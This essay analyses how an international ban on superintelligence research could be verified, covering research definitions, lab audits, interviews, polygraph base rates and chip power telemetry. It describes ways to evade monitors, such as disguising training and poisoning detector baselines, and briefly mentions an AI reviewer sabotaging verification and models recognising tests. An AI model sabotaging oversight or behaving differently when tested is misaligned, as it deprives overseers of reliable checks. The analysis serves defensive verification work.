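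Article VIII covers brain-inspired AI in principle, because it extends to paradigms other than machine learning. The notes say that the agreement could restrict research on these paradigms if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, and mention brain-inspired systems, evolutionary algorithms and the mapping of the brain's wiring. A neuroscientist who maps that wiring to study disease should therefore be free to continue, while a project to build a general learning system from the map should be controlled. Forbidding such a project only after it shows promise would repeat the weakness that the MIRI team sees in conditional promises to halt. The website's version avoids this by covering every such paradigm from the start, but it would involve far more scientists who pose no danger.

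### Other places to draw the line

Several of these verdicts depend on forecasting what a method will do. A lawyer's post on the forum LessWrong, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), objects to defining a ban on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) by its outcome. She argues that a ban on whatever could cause extinction can't take effect until it is too late, and that companies' lawyers will find ways around vague wording. She wants measurable limits and strict liability, which means punishing a breach regardless of intent. Her models are nuclear thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For AI, she suggests abilities such as autonomous replication or systematic deception, but only as illustrations.

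Those abilities are properties of a finished system, so they can't settle whether a paper on optimisers is legal. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. The parties could still define forbidden research numerically, for example as any method that cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed test score by more than 20% in a standard small experiment. Researchers would then have an incentive to divide their work, since three improvements that each cut compute by 15% would be legal and could together cut it by about 39%. A bigger problem is that scale-dependent improvements can look unimpressive in small experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues found, so the rule would allow some of the most important ones.

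The parties could also define the offence by something other than a method's effect. The table compares four ways of doing so.

| Rule | What an inspector would examine | What it wrongly catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved training methods | Training code, compared with the list | Harmless new methods for narrow models | Small runs, better data, software around finished models, and any discovery not yet in use |
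| No large-scale tests | Chip logs, cluster sizes, total FLOP | Big models for weather or medicine, safety tests | Discoveries that need few chips, theory |
| No publication or funding | Papers, code repositories, grants, company accounts | Theory, teaching, open academic work | Secret research inside companies and states |
| No AI systems doing AI research | What models write and run, and how well they do research | Programming help for legal projects | Human researchers, models on unmonitored chips |

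The approved list makes forecasting unnecessary. Inspectors at the data centre would check the code of any run above 10^22 FLOP against the list before the run began. The draft lets the technical body approve a set of small changes in advance so that minor repairs don't stop work. Because the list restricts only use, scientists could still legally discover and publish a better optimiser that no monitored data centre was allowed to run. The owner of a hidden cluster could then use it for free.

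A ban on large-scale tests would be more effective if good ideas usually needed large runs to show that they work. Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail at scale. Violators with only a few chips would then have many ideas without knowing which ones worked. But a few chips can be enough for important research, as the original transformer experiments showed. The draft treats a large search over training settings as a single run, but it apparently counts experiments on separate ideas separately, so sixteen H100s at full speed could complete about fifty runs a year, each just under 10^22 FLOP, without approval. To prevent this, a rule on tests would have to count the total compute used across a project.

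Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting publication and funding domestically, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep a job. This would probably discourage academics quickly, but it would do little to stop a company that funds its own work and keeps the results secret, as the leading companies already do with many of their methods. An effective ban on publishing would also leave inspectors with less evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, routinely searches the open scientific literature for clues, and Scher and colleagues propose the same for AI. An extreme version of a publishing ban is the American "born secret" doctrine, which makes nuclear weapons information secret by default.

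A ban on AI systems doing AI research has attracted political interest because it would address recursive self-improvement without restricting human scientists. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that the United States give China access to the world's chip supply on equal terms in exchange for a Chinese ban on recursive self-improvement. Both "AI systems doing AI research" and "recursive self-improvement" would need to be defined. The Center for American Progress noted that a 2026 open letter calling for international efforts to pace automated AI development did not specify the mechanisms.

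Scher suggests some possible limits on AI systems doing AI research. An agreement could cap code at 5% of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research ability. Inspectors could also screen what models write. But the cap on code would make models worse at all programming, including for hospitals and banks, and no current test can establish the upper limit of a model's ability. Screening has the same problem as ControlAI's bill, under which the same experiment may be legal if a person chose it and criminal if a machine did. Still, monitoring machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. If AI systems come to do most AI research, as Scher thinks likely within several years, a rule that ignores human scientists will also miss much less.

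The approved list is the easiest of these to check and would be the best place to start. If progress depends on large runs, the list and a limit on tests might be enough for a pause of a few years. But neither would stop a person with sixteen chips and a good idea, so parties that want a halt lasting decades also need something like Article VIII, and have to accept more disputes about its meaning.

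### Signs that the line is in the wrong place

The draft lets researchers, organisations and governments ask the Research Controls division for a ruling. Many requests in the first year would be normal. The number should then fall as people learn from earlier answers, if they can see them. If it keeps rising, or if people keep asking about the same kind of project, the wording is unclear. Requests on which the division's own staff disagree are even better evidence of unclear wording, because explaining more to researchers won't reduce them.

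Developers may also relabel forbidden work as exempt without changing much of it. Inspectors would have reason to look closely if a company that used to build general language models announced that it now made customer-service software, but kept the same engineers, model sizes and most of the code. They could test the claim by applying the system to an unrelated field. If it did almost as well there, little besides the label would have changed. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* compares this to tax avoidance, and roughly estimates that multinational companies keep within the letter of the law while still doing perhaps 80% of what it was supposed to stop.

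Disagreement between governments does the most harm to verification. If American officials class a project as controlled and Chinese officials class similar projects as forbidden, each side will eventually find what looks like cheating. Under the draft, a government that raises a concern must receive an acknowledgement within 36 hours and a clarification within five days. That procedure suits occasional misunderstandings, but hundreds of borderline projects would fill it with honest differences of interpretation, and a real violation could be mistaken for one of them.

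Before signing anything, the two governments could test whether they interpret the definition the same way by separately classifying the same hundred anonymous project descriptions. If they agreed on 95, a dispute procedure could handle the rest. If they agreed on only 70, nearly a third of such projects could look like violations to one side but not the other, and the drafters should rewrite the definition. This trial would be inexpensive and more informative than further debate over wording.

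Biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain experiments, including cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They could identify these experiments by the gene or organism involved. AI researchers have no comparable list of dangerous algorithms, because the same optimiser can be harmless in one model and worrying in another.

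### Who decides, and how the definition can grow

Every member country would send a representative to the Research Controls division, which could interpret the categories, move the boundary between controlled and forbidden research, and change the definition itself. The United States and China would hold the real power through their vetoes over the technical body. The head of that body could also move the research boundary through the thirty-day emergency procedure used for training thresholds, so a project could be legal in March, forbidden in April and legal again in May.

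The procedure for ordinary changes to the research boundary has a gap. Article VIII refers readers to Article III, which lists the articles whose technical definitions the technical body may propose to change, but that list omits Article VIII. Article III mentions the research boundary only in connection with emergencies. The drafters may have overlooked this, but negotiators would need to fix it, because otherwise the emergency route is the only one the text clearly provides.

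Scher and colleagues expect the forbidden categories to grow somewhat, for example to cover research into consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently. Officials would also have reason to be cautious, because they would be blamed for permitting a dangerous method, while hardly anyone would notice a useful paper they had stopped. Companies would push the other way by requesting many exceptions, which the technical body can authorise for activities it considers safe, even training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The vetoes protect against sudden changes in either direction but less against gradual ones, since neither Washington nor Beijing would want to contest every minor ruling.

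Scher himself warns that governments could misuse the machinery of a research ban for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. Proponents reply that the forbidden area is small and that fear of punishment would deter much of the research whatever the exact wording. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a writer using the name TsviBT wonders whether loose definitions are really a problem, given how often courts cope with them. The lawyer answers that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, but might not survive a comparable mistake about superintelligence.

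Deterring research and verifying a ban on it are different tasks. A vague law may deter most researchers from working in a field, and from much of the legal work near it, which would satisfy a government that only wanted to slow progress. But it is of little use to a rival government that needs evidence of compliance, because that government can't recognise violations.

Publishing rulings with reasons would make the boundary clearer and let outsiders check that the division treated American and Chinese projects alike. But explaining publicly why a particular optimiser is forbidden would also reveal that the optimiser works. The division would have to keep some of its most instructive rulings secret, leaving researchers to guess where the boundary lies in the cases that matter most.

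## Monitoring known laboratories and researchers

Once the parties agree on what research to forbid, the verification body has to find out whether anyone is doing it. It would start with the laboratories it already knows, where it can send inspectors and ask for documents. Even so, in a talk a few months before the MIRI draft came out, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points (*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, 2025). He described the proposed methods as "to some extent a kitchen sink approach", meaning that the verifiers would try many things and hope that they worked.

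Scher's 2026 paper turned that list into a catalogue of 28 candidate mechanisms: eight for finding hidden projects, twelve for monitoring declared organisations, five for checking what declared chips are doing, and three for keeping powerful models and methods from spreading. He ranked the mechanisms in each group informally, weighing their likely effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy and the research still needed to make them work. He didn't test any of them. Most of his evidence comes from precedents in other fields, few of which involve anything as hard to observe as research.

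### The routine at a declared laboratory

A laboratory would enter the system by declaring itself. Scher would require this of organisations and individuals whose legal work resembles forbidden research, or who have the skills and money to do forbidden research. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to declare themselves even if they only ran existing models. The Chemical Weapons Convention already obliges member states to declare relevant activities to its inspectors. A declaration only contains what the declarer chooses to disclose, so inspectors would have to compare the register of declarations with other evidence. If a company missing from the register recruited several former OpenAI engineers, or applied for approval of a training run, inspectors would have good reason to ask why it had not declared itself.

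Declared laboratories would then register their plans for controlled research before starting work. Software could read most of the plans and pass the doubtful ones to an inspector. American universities already send studies on human subjects to ethics boards, and drug companies send clinical trials to the Food and Drug Administration, though both reviews are much slower than automated screening would be. Registration would miss some discoveries because researchers can't know in advance what they will find. The hospital group that looked for tumours and found a general-purpose optimiser, for example, would have registered a harmless plan.

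Scher therefore sees registration mainly as a way to prevent accidental violations. It also removes an excuse, because if a laboratory does forbidden research, either the reviewers misjudged its plan or it bypassed registration, which is a serious breach in itself. Experiments that matched no registered plan would show that the system was failing, as would a growing number of plans so vague that almost any experiment could fit them.

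Inspectors need records to find such mismatches. Laboratories would keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of chip use, and hand over selected items on request. A signed ledger could stop them from rewriting the code records. Every day, a program would calculate a hash of the laboratory's code. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the code. The laboratory would sign the hash and send it to the verification body, but keep the code. If an inspector asked a year later for the code from a particular day, she could recalculate the hash and check that it matched the one the laboratory had sent.

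Scher considers records easier to introduce than resident auditors but weaker as evidence. A ledger proves that nobody has changed the recorded code, but not that the laboratory recorded all of it. Inspectors could look for gaps by comparing the records with the laboratory's products. If the laboratory released a model that ran much faster than the recorded code allowed, some of the work would be missing from the ledger.

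Scher ranks automated code review first for declared organisations. An AI system would read the laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, such as a file containing a new training algorithm. Inspectors would not see the rest, which would help protect trade secrets. Programmers already use AI tools such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot, but mainly to find bugs and security flaws. Recognising a forbidden method is harder, because the reviewer has to know which methods already exist and judge how much a new one would help.

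Inspectors would also have to make sure that the AI reviewer saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Scher also considers whether the reviewer might itself try to sabotage verification. Inspectors could measure how often it misses violations by planting forbidden methods in the code. If it found only 70 of 100 planted methods, it would probably miss at least 30% of real violations, since violators would try to disguise their work.

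The second method is to have resident auditors work full-time inside selected laboratories, where they could talk to staff and notice when a project no longer matched its description. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, normally two per plant. They walk around, interview people and check the daily logs. However, they work for the government of the country where the plant is, and a reactor has instruments they can read. Under the MIRI draft the auditors would come from the United States and China, so an American company could have Chinese auditors in its offices.

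The auditors would need to understand frontier research, and few people outside these laboratories do. An auditor who relied on former colleagues for explanations might gradually stop asking awkward questions. Rotating the auditors would help reveal this, because if a new auditor quickly found problems in a laboratory with a clean record, the previous one had probably been missing them.

Monitoring software on work devices would cover some of what the auditors couldn't watch. It could record file transfers, messages and the programs people use, and software could analyse most of this without an inspector reading it. Many companies and agencies already monitor their employees' devices, but letting outside inspectors oversee the monitoring would be new. The software would miss whatever people did on their own computers or discussed in person. Scher would address this by making high-risk staff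 work in secure rooms without personal devices, but he ranks this last of the twelve measures. Inspectors should be suspicious if finished results appear in the records without the usual drafts, failed runs and messages.

Laboratories would also submit regular statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research was under way or planned. This is modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of American companies to certify financial reports personally, with criminal penalties for false statements. Inspectors would see only the signatures, and Scher thinks the measure would be ineffective against a highly competent violator. But it is inexpensive, and it would force several people either to lie under threat of prosecution or to refuse. Inspectors could then investigate laboratories where someone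 refused to sign or resigned just before the signing date. The signatories should include people who would know about a secret project, since someone in marketing could sign honestly without knowing about it.

A laboratory could pass all these checks and still be cheating, so Scher also proposes that outside evaluators measure the abilities of its models. Since training runs and methods should have stopped improving under the ban, an unexplained jump in scores would suggest a hidden advance. But abilities are hard to predict from training, and newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A jump would therefore justify an investigation but not prove a violation.

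Chip research needs separate checks because Article VIII restricts it too. Scher would ask the companies that sell chip-design software, such as Synopsys and Cadence, to help ensure that customers use it only for permitted designs. The handful of companies that manufacture advanced chips could also report designs that are too fast or efficient.

### Article IX and interviews

Article IX of the MIRI draft provides the legal basis for much of this monitoring and divides the work between national and international officials. Every government would create or empower a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers working close to the banned research, explain the rules to them and punish violations. Scher and colleagues leave the exact penalties to each country, provided they are proportionate and severe enough to deter people. They also suggest that the parties might explore treating the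 deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

At the international level, the Research Controls division would develop ways to check that governments were enforcing the ban. Article IX says only that these methods "could include" interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors in high-risk organisations, so the two governments could sign the agreement and still disagree about whether to accept any of them. The division would report its findings to the Executive Council, keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible.

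American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on topics that the agreement now restricts, and people who still work on closely related topics. A researcher's home state could send an observer. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since it gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit.

An observer from an engineer's own government could protect her from threats or attempts to recruit her as a spy, whether she is Chinese and questioned by American officials or American and questioned by Chinese officials. But if her government were running the secret project, the observer would work for the violator, and she would probably be careful about what she said. Interviews are therefore more likely to expose a company hiding research from its government than a government hiding research from a rival.

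### How many people there are to monitor

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors listed for six models, including 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3. They then raised the total from 2,708 to 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little information to count. They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and somewhere between a few million and tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

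If each interviewer saw two people a day, 220 days a year, 12 interviewers could meet all 5,000 company researchers every year, and 160 could meet all the conference attendees. Interviewing ten million people with basic skills every year would take almost 23,000 interviewers. The two smaller groups would require few staff by the standards of large government agencies, but the interviewers would also need technical knowledge and time to check the answers.

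In his 2026 paper, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the total number of people relevant to frontier development. A list of today's researchers would become less complete during a halt of several decades, as students learned the field from already public books and papers. The list would become less useful faster if AI systems took over the research. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research, a violator may need only compute, and inspectors would have to examine what the models were doing instead of where people worked.

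### Why screening everyone mostly finds innocent people

The verification body could give tens of thousands of people a quick test and investigate those who failed, rather than interview everyone in depth. The test might be a short interview, a polygraph, or software that looks for suspicious patterns in their work. The problem is that violators would probably be rare.

If 20 of 20,000 researchers are doing forbidden research, a test that correctly flags 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent people would flag 18 violators and 999 innocent people. Only about one in 57 flagged people would be guilty. For half of them to be guilty, the test would have to flag less than 0.1% of innocent people.

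Congress once ordered a screening programme of about this size. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, had a polygraph programme that covered about 800 employees until Congress extended it to 13,000 in 1999 and about 20,000 a year later (Congressional Research Service, 2003). In 2001, partly because laboratory staff kept objecting, Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence on polygraphs.

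The National Research Council, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), worked through an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a more accurate polygraph than the research supports. If examiners set the test to catch 80% of spies, 1,606 people would fail it, and only 8 of them would be spies. If they set it to pass nearly all innocent people, only 41 people would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The council concluded that polygraph screening was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on.

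The table applies the council's rates to 20,000 researchers, 20 of whom are violators. It also shows what would happen if everyone who failed the test in the first example took a second, equally accurate test whose errors were unrelated to the first's.

| Test | People flagged | Violators among them | Violators missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 1,017 | 18 | 2 |
| The same, plus a second test for those flagged | 66 | 16 | 4 |
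| Polygraph set to catch most violators | 3,212 | 16 | 4 |
| Polygraph set to spare innocent people | 82 | 4 | 16 |

A second test helps a great deal, but only if its errors differ from the first test's. An innocent person who fails a polygraph because tests make her anxious will probably fail another one. The council saw good theoretical reasons to combine several kinds of screening but found no serious studies of how well this works. It also noted that doctors can use imperfect screening tests when a more accurate follow-up test exists, and that no such test exists for the polygraph.

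False alarms are easier to resolve in code review than in polygraph testing. If a laboratory makes 5,000 code changes a day and the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of them, there will be 50 false alarms a day, but an expert can settle many of them by reading the code. An investigator who wants to check a failed polygraph has no comparable document to read. It would be better to screen the work first and question people only about what the screening finds.

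Asking about something specific should also make the interviews more reliable. The council found that polygraphs distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection" when examiners ask untrained people about a particular incident. Screening questions have to be general, and the person answering may not know whether the truthful answer is yes. "Have you done any forbidden research?" is especially hard to answer because even the Research Controls division might need weeks to decide whether an optimiser is controlled or forbidden. "Who wrote this file, and why is it missing from the registered plan?" is much easier to answer and check.

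Screening may still be useful against an organised project, because inspectors need to find only one of its members. At the setting that flags few innocent people, the polygraph has a 20% chance of catching each violator. If all 20 violators worked on the same project and their results were independent, the chance of flagging at least one would be 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%, and inspectors would have only 82 people to investigate. But the results would probably not be independent, because a government running the project could choose and prepare its members. The council warned that people can learn to influence a polygraph, and that serious offenders have the most reason to try. The same setting would also miss four out of five violators working alone.

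Fear of a polygraph may be more useful than its results. The council thought that polygraphs could deter violations and lead people to admit them, if those people believed the machine worked. But it found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a dummy they believe is real. Scher still includes lie detection in his catalogue, because a weak signal can prompt further investigation. The danger is in treating a pass as proof of innocence. In the 20,000-person example, 18,983 people pass, and a government hiding violations could cite that number as evidence of compliance.

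### Keeping researchers in legal work

A ban would put many AI researchers out of the work they know best, and a secret project could offer to hire them. Article IX would therefore monitor where former and current researchers in sensitive areas work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow as a precedent. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create it in 1992, after the Soviet collapse left thousands of weapons scientists with little or no pay. From 1994 it paid them to do civilian research so they would be less tempted to sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea. A similar centre in Ukraine followed in 1995.

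*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that by the end of 2000 American money had paid for 590 projects through the two centres, employing about 9,700 senior weapons scientists. They earned $20 to $22 a day, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Estimates of the number of senior weapons scientists ranged from 30,000 to 75,000, so the American projects could have reached between an eighth and a third of them. The State Department relied on the scientists' governments to certify that the scientists had worked on weapons.

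The centres monitored their projects fairly thoroughly. Staff visited each institute at least once per project, interviewed scientists confidentially and compared timesheets with financial reports. Technical experts joined 44 of the 84 American audits in 1999 and 2000 and checked whether logbooks and results matched the hours claimed. At one Russian institute, scientists on two projects couldn't show they had done the work they charged for, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute resolved the problem.

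The State Department knew little about what the scientists did outside those projects. In 2000, 75% of the senior scientists spent four and a half months or less on American-funded work. The agreements gave monitors no right to ask what the scientists did for the rest of the year and did not forbid them to continue weapons research for their institutes. National Academies experts who assessed the Moscow centre thought it possible that some scientists were still spending part of their time on weapons. Monitors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, which left time to hide problems. Four biological institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence never applied for money, so the centre had no access to their scientists.

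Employment tracking under an AI ban would have similar gaps. A record that an engineer works for a medical software company doesn't show what she does in the evenings, or whether her employer lends her to a government project for three months. The verification body would learn more by comparing employment records with the laboratory's own logs. It could also look for groups of researchers with complementary skills who left their jobs around the same time and had no clear new employer. Some of these groups would be starting legal businesses, so again this pattern could justify questions but not an accusation.

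Some evidence suggests that paying the scientists worked. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a 2005 conference paper, reports a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, but those with Russian grants were not. The survey didn't measure what scientists did, and those who obtained Western grants may already have differed from the rest. The US Department of Energy, which ran a similar programme, sponsored the paper. According to Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), few scientists seem to have sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories, many to become traders or handymen. This is consistent with the grants having worked, but it also suggests that most scientists would never have sold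 their knowledge anyway.

Nobody had tracked every scientist who left the former Soviet bioweapons programme, so nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. The National Academies assessment noted that even one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could cause damage. One AI researcher who had worked out a much cheaper training method could also cause damage.

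The money helped Soviet scientists who needed an income, but many AI engineers could probably find legal work in ordinary software, medicine or robotics. Those who continued forbidden research might do so out of conviction or because their government asked them to, and a grant would be less likely to change their minds. Payments would probably be most useful for specialists whose skills had few legal uses, and in countries with few other technology jobs.

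A payment programme also needs criteria for ending support. GAO later criticised the Department of Energy's programme because it had none for deciding when scientists, institutes or countries no longer needed help. The host country can end the arrangement too. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* reported that, nearly twenty years after the Moscow centre was founded, Russia had been signalling for more than a year that it intended to withdraw. If a government left an AI agreement in the same way, the verification body would lose its interviews, auditors and access to employment records when it most needed to know what the country's researchers were doing.

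## Checking what AI chips are used for

Interviews and employment records mostly show inspectors what people and governments are willing to reveal. Chips are harder to conceal, and most new ideas about training have to be tested on them. Although a new algorithm can fit on a memory stick, a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Scher calls data centres and chips the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

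Checking chips is less effective for detecting small experiments, since about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed fewer than eight H100s. But a better method only becomes dangerous when somebody trains a capable model with it, and under the MIRI draft the largest clusters would be in declared facilities. Inspectors could look there for the results of forbidden research even if they never found the researchers.

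### What Article VII would require

Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, countries would accept continuous on-site checks of how much their declared clusters are used. Possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, devices inside the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators might also have to declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work. If these methods didn't give the verification body enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

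The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites to detect whether anyone has moved nuclear material. A camera in a data centre could show that a technician had moved a chip or plugged in a cable, but a chip looks the same whatever program it runs.

Inspectors could also limit what the hardware can do. With 2025 algorithms, training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so chips joined by slow cables could run models for customers but couldn't train a large model together. Inspectors can check cables more easily than programs. The limit would fail if somebody invented a training method that worked over slow connections, which is one reason Article VIII restricts research on decentralised training.

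Devices inside the chips would eventually let inspectors check remotely what the chips are used for. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. They expect that until the devices are ready, inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be kept switched off.

Military and intelligence data centres could have fewer foreign inspectors and more automated checks. This might persuade governments to sign, but it would give a government that wanted to cheat a reason to call a facility sensitive. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that unequal treatment could weaken the agreement if countries thought it unfair.

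### Measuring how much work the chips do

If an operator declares that a cluster spent the day answering customers' questions, inspectors could compare the electricity it used with the amount that work should need. The inspectors would own the meter, so the operator's software couldn't alter the reading. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, includes this kind of check, along with network taps and partial reruns of declared work.

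Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss. The main difficulty is that the energy an operation uses varies with things the meter can't measure, such as the chip's voltage and the format of the numbers. Inspectors have to accept any total that honest work could have produced. An operator who does the declared work with less energy than inspectors must allow can use the difference for undeclared work.

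As a share of the machine's capacity, the energy left for hidden work allows up to

h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden one. Suppose declared work uses half the machine and costs between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, while a hidden operation costs 1 unit. The hidden work could then equal a quarter of the machine's capacity. Uncertainty about cooling and other overheads adds a little more. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so the true limit is whichever of the two is lower.

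When the team measured this energy use on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, the worst-case limit was 1.16, so the meter could miss more work than the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. This is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule the team designed to use the same energy as honest work hid at least 0.41. The limit fell to 0.059 when inspectors could rerun the declared work and impose all the other restrictions the team considered.

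Even a margin of error of 0.059 is too large for a big facility. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, 5.9% of capacity is 590 chips, which could reach the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days at full speed. With 41% of capacity, the chips would take about three days. Power readings could expose a big discrepancy, but they couldn't confirm that a large data centre had stayed below the threshold.

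Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the declared work took place, which a meter can't confirm. To check this, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on a computer they trust and compare the results. The operator would have to keep the code, the inputs and some intermediate results, probably at a secure site because they contain trade secrets.

A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 0.32% of a year's work at the 10,000-chip facility. If the operator covered it with false entries in the work log, and all entries were the same size, inspectors who reran 300 random entries would have a 62% chance of finding at least one false one. With 1,000 entries, the chance would be 96%. But if the operator left the run out of the log entirely, only the power readings or some other measurement could reveal it.

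Comparing results exactly is hard because the same calculation on AI chips can give slightly different results each time. Inspectors would need to make the calculations reproducible or accept small differences, and a generous tolerance would make it easier for a dishonest operator to cheat.

### Telling training from other work

Inspectors can learn more about what a chip is used for if they look at the pattern of its activity as well as the total amount. Training takes about three times as much computation per word as inference, because the chip must also calculate how to adjust the network's parameters. Making the adjustment causes a short, distinctive change in the chip's power use.

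In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide every second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained software to recognise which runs were training AI models. It was right 98.2% of the time. The readings reveal nothing about the model or its data, which should make companies more willing to share them.

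The researchers then took turns disguising training and improving the detector. After learning from other disguises, the detector recognised at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips. On single chips, when the attackers could study how it worked, it recognised only 43% to 87% of training under disguises it had not seen before. The harder problem is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say their results would hold against such an operator only if the chips had tamper-resistant readings, which do not exist yet.

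The detector also wrongly flagged about 3% of the periods when a chip wasn't training. With 30-second periods, that rate would produce about 88 false alarms a day on one busy chip. Inspectors would have to wait for several alarms close together before responding.

An outside probe avoids the problem of false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100 (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). From five-second recordings, their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. It also caught at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises they tried. Under the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, or at least 98% after they added a rule that looks for the parameter adjustment. The disguises made training 28% to 69%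 slower.

The detectors in both studies needed examples of training to learn from, and they did worst on disguises missing from those examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. This suits an agreement where operators must declare everything they run, because any undeclared work breaks the rules, whether or not it is training.

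The system flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings of training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only half an hour of that time, so the test is weak evidence about how often the system would interrupt a busy data centre. The test also used only one chip and one model, which had 168 million parameters and was far smaller than the models companies sell.

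The recordings of permitted work need as much protection as the meter. When Kimpson added 18 recordings of training to the 340 recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the system stopped detecting the best-disguised training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to watch the operator make the recordings and later test the system by running training themselves, because a monitor that never raises an alarm might be broken.

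A single power meter might eventually be enough to check a whole data centre for AI training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, presents a method that looks for the regular pattern training produces in a data centre's total power use, but tests it only on simulated data.

None of these tools can show whether training is forbidden research. A small experiment with a forbidden optimiser may look exactly like a hospital training a small model. Research on better ways to run a finished model may look like ordinary inference. Inspectors would have to read the code to tell the difference.

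### Reviewing methods and approving models

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would check a mid-sized run against the approved list. The developer would have to provide all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. They couldn't take data or storage devices away. The verification body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's behaviour was worrying.

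The review could expose research that inspectors had missed. Suppose a hidden team uses a small cluster to invent a much better training method. To benefit fully from it, the team needs many more chips, and most large clusters are in declared facilities. If the team submits the real code, inspectors will see a method that isn't on the list. If it submits ordinary code and runs something else, a rerun of part of the training should give different results. The team can avoid both risks by never using a declared cluster, but then it can use only the chips it can hide.

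Scher counts this review among the most valuable mechanisms in his catalogue. Much of it could begin soon because AI tools can already help people read code, but the approved list would have to exist first. The data is harder to check. In 2023, researchers proposed ways to verify which data a model learned from, but Scher thinks they need more work before inspectors can use them. A hidden team that improved its data rather than its algorithm might therefore pass the review.

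Another safeguard is to let declared chips run only approved models. This would stop a team that had secretly trained a forbidden model from running thousands of copies of it in declared data centres. The verification body could instead ban particular models or allow any model below a certain size, but Scher favours a list of approved models because nobody can reliably show that an unlisted model cannot do forbidden research.

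Chips would have to prove which model they were running, and today's secret, proprietary software makes that difficult. The nearest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record. The verification body would also have to decide which models are safe. Developers can remove material about AI research from a model's training data or train the model to refuse such work, but neither method is robust yet.

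The table shows how far each check had come by late 2026.

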